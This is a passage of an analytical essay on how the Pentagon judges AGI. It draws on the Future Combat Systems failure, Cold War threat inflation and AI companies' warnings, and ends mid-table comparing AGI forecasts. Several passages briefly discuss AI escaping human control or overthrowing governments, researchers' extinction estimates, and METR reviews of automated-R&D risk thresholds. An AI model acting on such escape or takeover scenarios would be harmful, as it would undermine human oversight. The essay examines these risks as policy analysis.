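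Earlier Army plans had put a lightweight successor to the tank in service between 2015 and 2020, but Shinseki wanted a unit in the field by 2010. In late 2001 the Army moved the start of full development forward from 2006 to 2003. The director of DARPA, which ran the program's early phase, had publicly called FCS high-risk even on the slower schedule.

Full development began in May 2003, when only 40% of the critical technologies were close to maturity. Pentagon policy called for all of them to be mature by then, according to GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Francis 2009, *Defense Acquisitions*). The Army expected to finish the rest within three years.

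| | Estimate in 2003 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of software code | 33 million | 114 million (2009) |
| Weight of a manned vehicle | 19 tons | 29 tons (2009) |
| Total program cost, in 2003 dollars | $77.8 billion | $120.2 billion (2005) |
| First unit ready for combat | December 2010 | August 2015 (2007) |

Much of the cost increase came from the Army's own choices, such as restoring equipment it had earlier postponed. But when the Army cut the program back to 14 systems in 2007, about as many as in 2003, the estimate fell only to $113.2 billion, 45% more than the original.

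In May 2003, the Army expected its first unit to be ready in seven years and seven months. In December 2007, more than four years later, it still expected to wait seven years and eight months.

The order of work was a more basic problem. GAO found in 2008 that nobody had fully defined how the network would function, and that its first major test would come in 2012, after the Army had finalized the vehicles' designs. Engineers therefore had to decide how much armor to leave off before anyone knew whether the network could replace that armor. As the designs matured, the vehicles gained ten tons, and the Army had to give up the C-130 as their main transport.

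In April 2009 Secretary of Defense Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the vehicles. He said their design, which relied on better information to make up for thinner armor, did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also disliked the contract's fees. The Pentagon formally ended the whole program that June, though some of the drones, robots and sensors continued for a time under another name.

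RAND puts the money spent at about $14 billion, and IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* puts it at about $18 billion. The Lexington Institute's *Army's Canceled Future Combat System Wasn't A Total Waste Of Money* cites a trade publication's figure of $19.9 billion, which includes the fees for ending Boeing's contract.

### Why the warnings did not stop it

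GAO warned the Army before full development began, and suggested breaking the program into smaller pieces, allowing more time or demonstrating more of the technology first. GAO's March 2005 testimony, *Defense Acquisitions*, proposed building a first stage from mature technology and keeping the remaining ideas as demonstrators until they were ready.

RAND found that the Army's technical experts were either left out of the early planning or unable to get its problems taken seriously. Some later review teams lacked expertise, and others included people with ties to the program. Army leaders had also promised so much in public that program officials found it hard to relax the requirements. The Army didn't have enough engineers to manage the work, so it made Boeing almost a partner. Francis warned that this gave the government a stake in decisions it was supposed to oversee. He also said the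 defense secretary's staff did little to enforce the Pentagon's own standards until about the last two years.

The Army responded to some evidence by letting the vehicles grow heavier and trying to send finished equipment to troops in Iraq early. But RAND concluded that the Army's central idea of how the brigade would fight stayed the same. The Army's belief in that idea changed too little when the evidence changed, which is the same fault critics find in official doubt about AGI.

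Future Combat Systems also weakens the claim that bureaucracies resist new technology. The Army embraced a radical idea that offered it a larger role in future wars and new vehicles for its brigades. An institution that judges technology by its own interests will doubt what threatens it and believe too easily in what helps it, so a fair assessment of the Pentagon's views on AGI depends on whether AGI seems to threaten the Pentagon or help it.

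### Was the idea wrong, or only early?

RAND judged the Army's intent "largely correct" and blamed the execution. Francis also thought it was sound to design a combat network deliberately rather than assemble one from separate systems. The war in Ukraine has provided stronger evidence for their view than any available when they wrote.

Ukrainian units combine drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on shared digital maps, and they can often direct artillery or an attack drone at a target within minutes. By most estimates, drones came to cause the majority of casualties on both sides. Much of the equipment started as cheap commercial technology, and the satellite internet service that carries much of Ukraine's data didn't exist when Gates cancelled FCS.

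Besides faster targeting, however, the theory predicted that the side with the better network would dominate. In Ukraine, both armies had drones and learned to jam them. Soldiers who gathered for an attack were easy to see, so the front moved slowly for years. Information did not replace mass either, because each army used up hundreds of thousands of drones, and later millions. Tanks proved very vulnerable, but their crews responded by welding on cages and extra plates.

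People can always defend a failed forecast by saying it was early, so the exact forecast matters. The Army's plan required that, by about 2010, a networked force with vehicles of around 20 tons would survive as well as one with heavy tanks. Nothing in the war in Ukraine supports that prediction. The looser prediction, that armies would find and hit targets much faster if they linked their sensors to their weapons, has come true, but more than a decade after the date the Army's program depended on.

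The Pentagon's Maven system, which grew out of a 2017 project to analyze drone video with AI, delivers some of what FCS promised. In exercises, about 20 soldiers using it have reportedly matched the output of a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 people in 2003. The military adds Maven to existing forces, whose tanks still have their armor if the software fails.

Some critics think the Pentagon is repeating its old mistake. *The US Military Rigged a War Game* likens the current effort to link all US forces with the help of AI to the concepts that Van Riper defeated in 2002. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 supports part of this worry, because an error in a shared network reaches everyone who relies on it. That is a reason to check Maven's output, but it is a much smaller problem than having built a brigade that could not survive without its network.

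### Betting on a date

A program that depends on when a technology will arrive can fail even if the forecast is right about the technology's direction. The Army had to choose a date because many other decisions depended on it, including the design of the vehicles and the funding for older equipment. According to RAND, the Army underfunded upgrades to its existing forces by $14 billion in the 2002 budget plan, partly to pay for future forces. When the new technology came late, the Army lacked both the new brigades and some of the upgrades it had given up for them.

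Shinseki's plans also produced a program that made no such bet. While it waited for FCS, the Army ordered the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle based on a Canadian design already in production. The Stryker was much less ambitious than FCS, and it later needed extra protection against roadside bombs, but the Army signed the contract in November 2000 and sent the first Stryker brigade to Iraq three years later.

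The same reasoning applies to AGI. An official who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2035 should still refuse to approve a warship that can't sail without it, because a delay of even five years would leave the ship in port. The official can meanwhile pay for tests, or for software that works on existing ships. FCS supports that kind of caution, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since the program's delays came mostly from radios, armor weight and the difficulty of combining so many unfinished systems. An official who ignores AGI is still betting on dates, because a ship designed today around a large human crew and meant to serve until 2065 also depends on a forecast.

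## Threat inflation, and why it has not produced alarm about AGI

The Army believed too readily in Future Combat Systems because the program promised it a larger role. Defense institutions also have reasons to believe too readily in dangers, and research on threat inflation suggests that they often do. On that theory, the Pentagon should have been among the first to warn about AGI, which some AI engineers describe as a threat to human survival. But its leaders have said little about AGI, and its chief technology officer has dismissed the best-known warning.

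If people who usually exaggerate threats see nothing here to exaggerate, the threat may be small. But their silence could also mean only that nobody in the Pentagon would gain by raising the threat.

### Why institutions exaggerate

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, sort scholars' competing explanations for threat inflation into four groups. Realists argue that leaders cannot know a rival's plans, so they prepare for the worst, and their fears look exaggerated only in hindsight. Psychologists blame common errors of reasoning, such as attributing a rival's arms purchases to aggression and one's own to self-defense. Constructivists study how a nation's identity shapes what it fears. Other scholars think politicians and officials exaggerate threats because they benefit.

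Benjamin Friedman develops the argument about benefits in the Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*. A new bomber costs each taxpayer a little, so few people bother to find out whether the country needs it, while the Air Force, the manufacturer and the towns around its factories care a great deal about whether it gets built. The government also knows more than anyone else about the threat, because few others can afford to watch foreign missile bases, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking its claims. Officials can exaggerate without lying, by describing a frightening possibility and leaving out how unlikely it is.

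Financial self-interest probably explains why companies exaggerate threats better than it explains why officials do, as The National Interest's *Why We Exaggerate Dangers* points out. Officials have more to fear from blame. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, writes that Cold War analysts leaned toward the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. He adds that they rarely considered how American preparations might change Soviet plans. The extra preparations could therefore increase the danger the analysts feared.

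Exaggeration can look like prudence, so *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) proposes four signs of exaggeration. Officials may make claims that disinterested experts would find implausible, assume the worst on many unrelated questions, or demand less proof for alarming reports than for reassuring ones. They may also use circular reasoning, such as by citing a dictator's hostility as evidence of hidden weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

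### The record, including a warning that came too late

Official estimates since 1945 include large errors in both directions.

| Subject | Estimate | What proved true |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Soviet heavy bombers, as projected in 1955–57 | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1961, as projected in 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
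| Soviet Backfire bombers in early 1984, as projected by Team B in 1976 | About 500 | About 235 |
| Iraqi chemical weapons in 2002 | 100–500 metric tons | No stockpile |

U.S. intelligence underestimated the Soviet nuclear threat. The official *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date three days before President Truman announced that the Soviets had already tested a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the office responsible had cut itself off from almost the whole defense and foreign policy establishment.

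Within a year the agency made the opposite mistake. In August 1950 it estimated that the Soviets had 25 usable bombs, but Garthoff notes that they had no stockpile of ready weapons. That December an official estimate said Moscow might already have decided on war. The political scientist Mueller argues in *Simplicity and Spook* (2005) that exaggerating foreign threats has been common since at least 1945. In an exchange at Cato Unbound (2006), he described a habit of "massive extrapolation", in which people treat an unpleasant surprise as a sign that the world has become much more dangerous and will get worse.

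The bomber gap began with an air display near Moscow in 1955, where the same ten new bombers probably flew past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft under repair, inferred a total of up to 40. American officials soon projected hundreds. The CIA noticed the mistake fairly quickly. A memorandum, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, compared a projection of about 220 bombers by mid-1957 with evidence of only 65 to 85. Photographs from U-2 spy planes and studies of Soviet factories largely ended the scare by 1958.

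By then a bigger overestimate had begun. Before 1957, analysts correctly expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be operational in 1960 or 1961. After the Soviets tested such a missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the analysts moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and projected a rapid buildup.

Each service's estimate of Soviet missile numbers depended partly on what it had to gain. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reports that in a 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. A large Soviet force would have justified more money for the Air Force's bombers and missiles, perhaps at the other services' expense. The Army and Navy may therefore have had selfish reasons for their lower estimate, but it was closer to the truth.

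Better evidence settled most of the argument. The agencies' joint estimate for mid-1961 had already fallen to between 140 and 200 missiles, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. Satellites then photographed enough of the Soviet Union to show that most of the suspected missile sites did not exist. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in a report the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50 and predicting about 250 by mid-1963. The United States had in fact been ahead, possibly since 1959.

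In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let outside experts, who became known as Team B, make their own assessments from the agency's secret evidence. Critics had complained that official estimates of Soviet missiles had become too low after the missile gap. The best-known Team B panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, wrote a report that the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints in part. The panel accused the intelligence agencies of ignoring the possibility that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. The criticism had some basis, since Soviet military writers did discuss how to win one.

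Team B was less convincing about weapons. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one anyway. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their nuclear forces. Team B had been pushing for more alarm when the estimates were already too high. In *Team B*, two experts later examined whether the exercise had contributed to the American military buildup of the 1980s, but its influence is hard to separate from that of other events, such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

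Iraq is the clearest case of political leaders using a threat to sell a policy. Kaufmann argues that President George W. Bush's administration decided on regime change first and looked for public support afterward. Most experts had thought the United States could contain Saddam Hussein. In 2002 the administration began to portray him as a madman who could not be deterred by threats of retaliation. But an intelligence estimate that October judged him unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction.

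Kaufmann is too generous to the intelligence agencies in blaming only political leaders for the errors. In the same estimate, the agencies wrongly said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They may have been compensating for an earlier underestimate, because inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War had found a much larger nuclear program than the agencies expected.

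Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" are harder to judge. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta used the phrase in October 2012, while pressing Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, to describe a computer attack that would cause physical destruction and kill people. Since then hackers have cut power to parts of Ukraine for a few hours, and in 2017 the NotPetya attack cost companies around the world roughly $10 billion. No known cyberattack on the United States has caused anywhere near the 2,400 deaths at Pearl Harbor. But Panetta gave neither a date nor a probability, so nobody can score his warning.

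Famous mistakes are a poor guide to how often officials exaggerate threats. Garthoff's list of lesser errors from the 1950s is probably a fairer sample. It has five overestimates, including those of Soviet submarines and aircraft carriers, and four underestimates, including those of medium bombers and military spending. He thinks none of these errors had much influence on policy, whereas the bomber and missile gaps caused public alarm. Institutions may not overestimate threats much more often than they underestimate them, but the overestimates probably do more damage because somebody has a reason to publicize them.

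### Why officials have been quiet about AGI

An air display and a satellite helped set off two of these alarms. AI companies have produced many more striking results since 2024, yet no armed service or intelligence agency seems to have made AGI one of its main public warnings. Several explanations are consistent with this, but their other predictions differ.

One explanation is that no service or contractor would gain a program from alarm about AGI. A missile gap justifies buying missiles, which companies build and the Air Force operates, but nobody knows what weapon an AGI gap would justify buying. If this explanation is right, the people who stand to profit from AGI should be giving the loudest warnings, and alarm should spread through the Pentagon as it buys more AI.

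AI companies have warned of danger more loudly than the armed services have. That makes them unusual contractors. According to the Cato Institute chapter, arms makers generally leave talk of danger to officers and politicians, who seem less biased. But there is little sign that alarm about AGI has spread inside the Pentagon as it has bought more AI. Its officials may not need to invoke AGI to get money. The budget request for fiscal year 2026 included about $13 billion for autonomous systems, which they could justify by pointing to the use of drones in Ukraine.

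AGI may also threaten what the services already do. Friedman argues that agencies promote dangers that suit their existing methods and "will not hype threats that seem to require doctrinal innovation". A machine that planned campaigns better than a general's staff would require major changes in doctrine. If Friedman is right, we would expect officers to welcome AI that helps with their present work and resist AI that would replace it. They have welcomed Maven, but there is less evidence of resistance. Congress put the services' deputy chiefs on its AGI committee, and no service seems to have objected in public.

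The warnings about cyberattacks count against a strict version of Friedman's claim, since defending networks also required new methods and specialists. However, by the time Panetta spoke, those warnings had an institutional sponsor in Cyber Command, which the Pentagon had created in 2010. A permanent AGI office of the kind Harrigan proposed would show whether the lack of a sponsor is the only obstacle to official warnings about AGI. If the office received its own budget and warnings followed, the lack of a sponsor would look like the main reason for their earlier absence. If the services tried to deny the office funding, that would suggest they saw AGI as a threat to themselves.

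Officials lack their usual advantage in knowledge because private companies own the technology. In 1960 an Air Force officer could tell critics that they had not seen the secret evidence, but an official who discusses AGI today usually knows less than an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI. We would therefore expect warnings to come from company employees, as Coxon's did in September 2026. But knowing little about Soviet missiles made officials more alarmed. Private companies also own most American computer networks, and Panetta still warned of attacks on them. Private ownership therefore helps explain why company employees speak first, but not why officials stay calm.

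Fears of a missile gap grew when analysts had almost nothing to photograph, so the absence of an enemy AGI to photograph is not enough to explain the lack of alarm about AGI. The analysts had seen a successful Soviet test but could not see what came next, so they had to prove a negative, as Bird and Bird put it. Chinese AI developers have also had visible successes, but they let anyone download many of their best models. Americans can test these models and find that they are some months behind, which leaves less room for exaggeration than Soviet secrecy did. When DeepSeek surprised American officials in 2025, their alarm was mostly about Chinese competition.

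Warnings that AI could escape human control face a different obstacle. Security institutions mainly watch foreign adversaries, but the first dangerous system might belong to an American company. Still, the Pentagon warned for years about climate change, which has no enemy behind it, until Trump's appointees rejected the subject in 2025. That reversal suggests that political leaders' wishes can matter more than whether a danger has an enemy behind it. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) uses climate change and China as two examples of attempts to persuade through fear.

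Officials may also be afraid of looking foolish. If so, they would say more in private than in public, and former officials would speak more freely than serving ones. The IST survey, in which most respondents expected AGI within ten years, fits this explanation, though its sample was probably skewed. Danzig and Beall, who have urged the Pentagon to prepare for advanced AI, had left government before they gave the views quoted earlier.

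Serving officials should have become less afraid of embarrassing themselves by talking about AGI in the autumn of 2026, when Coxon's warning reached a huge audience and the president made "super intelligence" the government's official term. They have not become noticeably more outspoken since, but two months is a short time to judge by.

The fear of blame may even discourage warnings about AGI. An analyst whose job was to count Soviet missiles would have been blamed for missing some. But until Congress ordered the steering committee in December 2025, no senior Pentagon official seems to have had the specific job of watching for AGI. Anyone who raised a false alarm would have been singled out as foolish, while no particular official would have been blamed for missing AGI.

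The lack of a sponsor and of a responsible official are the explanations that best fit the evidence. Both also explain why the Pentagon can be enthusiastic about AI but quiet about AGI. The evidence is thin, though, and officials who had honestly concluded that AGI was far off would have behaved in much the same way.

### The race with China

Officials have been worried about AI in general. Many describe its development as a race with China, and some critics regard this description as a form of threat inflation that suits the government better than alarm about AGI.

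The boldest version came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission used "AGI" to mean systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as most people define it.

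So at least one official body has raised an alarm about AGI. But the commission only advises Congress, which has not funded the project the commission wanted. It has no weapons programs or military careers to protect, and it studies China, so a Chinese threat makes its work more important.

Critics objected that the commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. In March 2025, former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks argued that China might respond to an American crash program to build AGI with sabotage, less than two months after Wang's "AI War" advertisement appeared. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should take over AGI development, but warns that a careless government project could do more harm than leaving the work to companies. Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that the project's leaders should be ready to abandon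 the race if they find they cannot build AGI safely.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the story of an AI race survives because companies can cite it to avoid regulation and it gives politicians a simple message. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but Congress did not pass the ban. Abiri also doubts that winning would achieve much, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He is not skeptical about AGI itself, and thinks that racing makes it more likely that someone will deploy a system nobody can control.

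China's AI industry is a serious competitor, so talk of competition isn't an exaggeration. But the public evidence doesn't support a confident claim that China's leaders are racing to build AGI. As late as March 2026, Senator Banks was asking the Pentagon to find out what those leaders thought about AGI. It would also be circular to infer that China must be racing because AGI would be decisive, and then cite that race as proof that AGI would be decisive.

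The warning about China also supports what the Pentagon already wants to do. An official who says China may win is arguing for more money and fewer restrictions, but warning that AGI could escape human control may mean arguing for delay and against the companies that supply the Pentagon's newest tools. If officials exaggerate the dangers that help them get what they want, we would expect them to talk a great deal about China and very little about losing control of AGI, which is roughly what they have done since 2024.

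Institutions with something to gain have been quicker to adopt the language of a national crash program. In November 2025 an executive order compared the urgency of the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program for speeding up science with AI, to that of the Manhattan Project. The department's laboratories stood to receive much of the work, and the order did not depend on AGI being near.

### What the silence is worth

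Bayes' rule applies to an institution's silence as well as to its stated doubts. Suppose an outsider sees a 20% chance that a rival is building a new kind of bomber. Such a bomber would help the Air Force argue for more money. If the Air Force would stay silent 10% of the time when the bomber exists and 60% of the time when it doesn't, its silence should lower the outsider's estimate to 4%.

Suppose the outsider also thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will become a serious danger within ten years. Few people in the Pentagon would benefit from warning about it, so officials might stay silent 80% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. Their silence should then lower the outsider's estimate only to about 18%.

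These percentages are invented, but history gives some reason to expect such a difference. The Army was slow to prepare for fighting insurgents, and according to the Cato Institute chapter, a separate drug enforcement agency exists because the FBI was reluctant to pursue drug criminals. Insurgents and drug traffickers were real problems, but dealing with them would have meant new kinds of work for organizations that were comfortable with what they already did.

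If American intelligence had strong evidence of a secret Chinese project on the verge of AGI, many people would have reasons to reveal it, including China hawks in Congress, AI companies and officials who want larger budgets. The evidence would probably have leaked, or at least appeared in speeches. None has surfaced, which is a fairly good reason to doubt that American officials have it, though China could have a project they haven't found.

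The Pentagon's silence is much weaker evidence about the danger from AGI that an American company builds, because hardly anyone in the Pentagon would gain by pointing that danger out. A reassuring assessment from the steering committee would be stronger evidence than silence, since Congress has made its members responsible for the question and they could be blamed for a mistake. Even then, outsiders would need to know whether the committee had tested the most advanced models or relied on what the companies told it.

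## Warnings from AI companies: how far to discount them and how they have fared

AI companies warn about AGI far more often than the Pentagon does, and they sell the technology they warn about. Officials should discount those warnings, but how much depends on whether the companies would give the same warnings if AGI were far away and on how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

### The charge that talk of AGI pays

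In his November 2025 essay for Perry World House, Jon Lindsay argues that any discussion of AGI has to begin with the incentives to exaggerate it. AI companies stand to profit from AGI, and the safety rules they ask for would make it harder for smaller companies to compete. Defense contractors and procurement offices can sell weapons by warning that China or Russia could win the race. Lindsay adds that visions of paradise and of apocalypse are equally useful for selling AI.

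*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such exaggeration could last for years. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment fairly soon, but the promises of "deep hype" are too distant and vague for anyone to check now. Venture capital investors, who fund companies with no immediate profits in the hope of enormous growth, help keep it going. When a vague promise fails, its promoters can also redefine it, which the promoters of a narrowly defined product such as insulin cannot do.

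Some statements fit the description of deep hype well, such as OpenAI head Sam Altman's claim that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, which nobody can test in 2026. But in the same June 2025 essay he predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and in mathematics they did. Company leaders have made several predictions with dates close enough to check, and these don't fit the description.

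The deep hype paper is also theoretical. It can explain why people might keep believing in AGI without evidence, but it can't show whether the belief is false. Hype can even help a prediction come true, since the money it raises pays for chips and researchers, though the X-ray laser showed that money doesn't guarantee success.

### Lindsay's "approximately zero"

Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, a much higher standard than matching skilled humans at most tasks. A machine could do nearly all of a staff officer's work and still not meet that definition, so his estimate is less relevant to defense planning than it sounds.

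One of his reasons is that stories about AGI contradict themselves. He cites a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie that describes AI as both a key source of order and a destabilizing force, and says one can derive any conclusion from a contradiction. He is right about the logic, but the two descriptions need not conflict, because a technology can stabilize some relationships and upset others, as nuclear weapons did. Confusion about AGI's effects would also have no bearing on whether anyone can build it.

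Lindsay also thinks forecasters extrapolate from data that are open to dispute. Others had similar doubts around that time. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, as saying that many people had moved their dates later over the previous year as they realized how "jagged" AI's performance was. Poor data are a reason to consider a wide range of dates, but they don't justify a probability near zero for 2041, sixteen years after Lindsay was writing.

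Lindsay's most important premise is that machines cannot supply judgment. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Officers often describe fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Lindsay grants that sensors can observe, weapons can act and AI can fill in missing data. But he argues that judgment, in which he includes goals, values and meanings, guides the whole cycle and is as human now as it was in the Bronze Age.

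"Judgment" covers both choosing what to fight for and working out how to win. For example, a government decides to defend a strait, and its naval staff decides where to lay the mines. Lindsay may well be right that no machine cares who wins a war. But AGI, as most people define it, only has to be good at working out how to win, and a machine that planned campaigns better than any general would change war even if humans set all its goals.

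The evidence on means shifted partly against Lindsay in 2026. In November of that year, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Toby Ord still sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI solved one of the most famous open problems without that ability.

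Lindsay names no result that would change his mind, and it is hard to think of one, because his argument rests on what machines are, not what they can do. A probability that starts very close to zero also stays low even after strong evidence. If an official starts at 0.1% and sees evidence 100 times as likely if AGI is coming as if it isn't, the official's estimate should rise only to 9%. Lindsay's warnings about everyday problems have held up better. He listed too much trust in automated systems among the real dangers, and within months a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

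### Discounting a source without ignoring it

By Bayes' rule, a company's warning about AGI is weak evidence if the company would give it whether or not AGI was near. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, and so do results that people with no stake in the answer have checked.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote in his September 2026 resignation post that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Resigning cost him money. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned a stake in OpenAI and could have benefited from the post's wide reach, but he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry,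 which was an unlikely way to promote OpenAI's shares. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, an admission that makes him more believable because it weakened his story. He feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, soon agreed publicly with Coxon and said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A company gains little when a senior scientist says this about its central safety problem.

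This is good evidence that some people who build AI are sincerely afraid of it. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because a researcher who wrongly expected disaster might also resign. These researchers' views are also not independent, because people who think AGI is impossible seldom apply to work at Anthropic, and the people who work there see the same results and talk to each other. Suppose such alarm would be 80% likely if the danger were real and 60% likely if it weren't. An outsider who thought there was a 20% chance that the danger was real should then raise that to 25%. That is a small increase, but Emil Michael allowed for less when he blamed the reaction on a fear of change.

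When a company's warning comes with a request for regulation, officials should look at whom the proposed rule would hurt. Costly licensing could protect large companies from small ones, as Lindsay suspects, but a pause would mostly hurt the leading companies. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, called for a pause in November, speaking as a private citizen. He said in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. He saw a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His proposal would keep OpenAI from improving its main product, so a desire for sales doesn't explain it.

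Companies can also have reasons to play danger down, especially when they assess models they want to sell. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that deals with AI doing AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. An official might therefore discount a company's claims about its future products and revise upward its estimates of the risk from its current ones.

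Revenue claims need similar care. Companies often quote "annualized" revenue, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. They can also count either the full price of sales made through partners or only their own share. Someone who leaks a wrong figure to a journalist risks little. A company takes a greater risk if it puts a false figure in a document like the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, because American law lets investors sue over material misstatements in it. Even accurate revenue figures are weak evidence about AGI. They show that customers find today's AI worth paying for, which counts against the idea that the companies are selling only promises about future AI.

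### What AI could do by late 2026

The best evidence about AI's abilities comes from mathematics, where outsiders can check the answers. In 2023, as Patel recounts, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high school competition, and in 2025 they reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the fall of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier listed whether AI could ever solve such a problem among the topics of its interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt.

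Alpöge works at Anthropic, so he has an interest in Claude's success. But Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result the day after he posted the roughly 17 million lines of code. The claim doesn't depend on Alpöge's word, so readers don't have to discount it because of his employer.

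AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies. The news outlet Infobae reported in October that, according to Anthropic's filing, Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Whether this speeds up AI research matters more for AGI forecasts, because faster research could produce still better AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study whether the company's models were improving faster. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR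 guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

This evidence is better than a company's own announcement but weaker than a Lean proof. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers have to trust the evaluators' judgment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Two weeks after its assessment, METR published a broader update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

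AI still has weaknesses that matter in most jobs. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) concedes that models are less productive because they learn poorly, and that they cannot yet automate all office work.

### The forecasts against the results

Several well-known forecasts can now be checked, at least in part. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and started an investment fund based on similar expectations. A group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also worked at OpenAI, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The table also includes predictions by Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon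 Musk, who founded the AI company xAI.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 | Much too cautious |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Happened in July 2025 | Too cautious |
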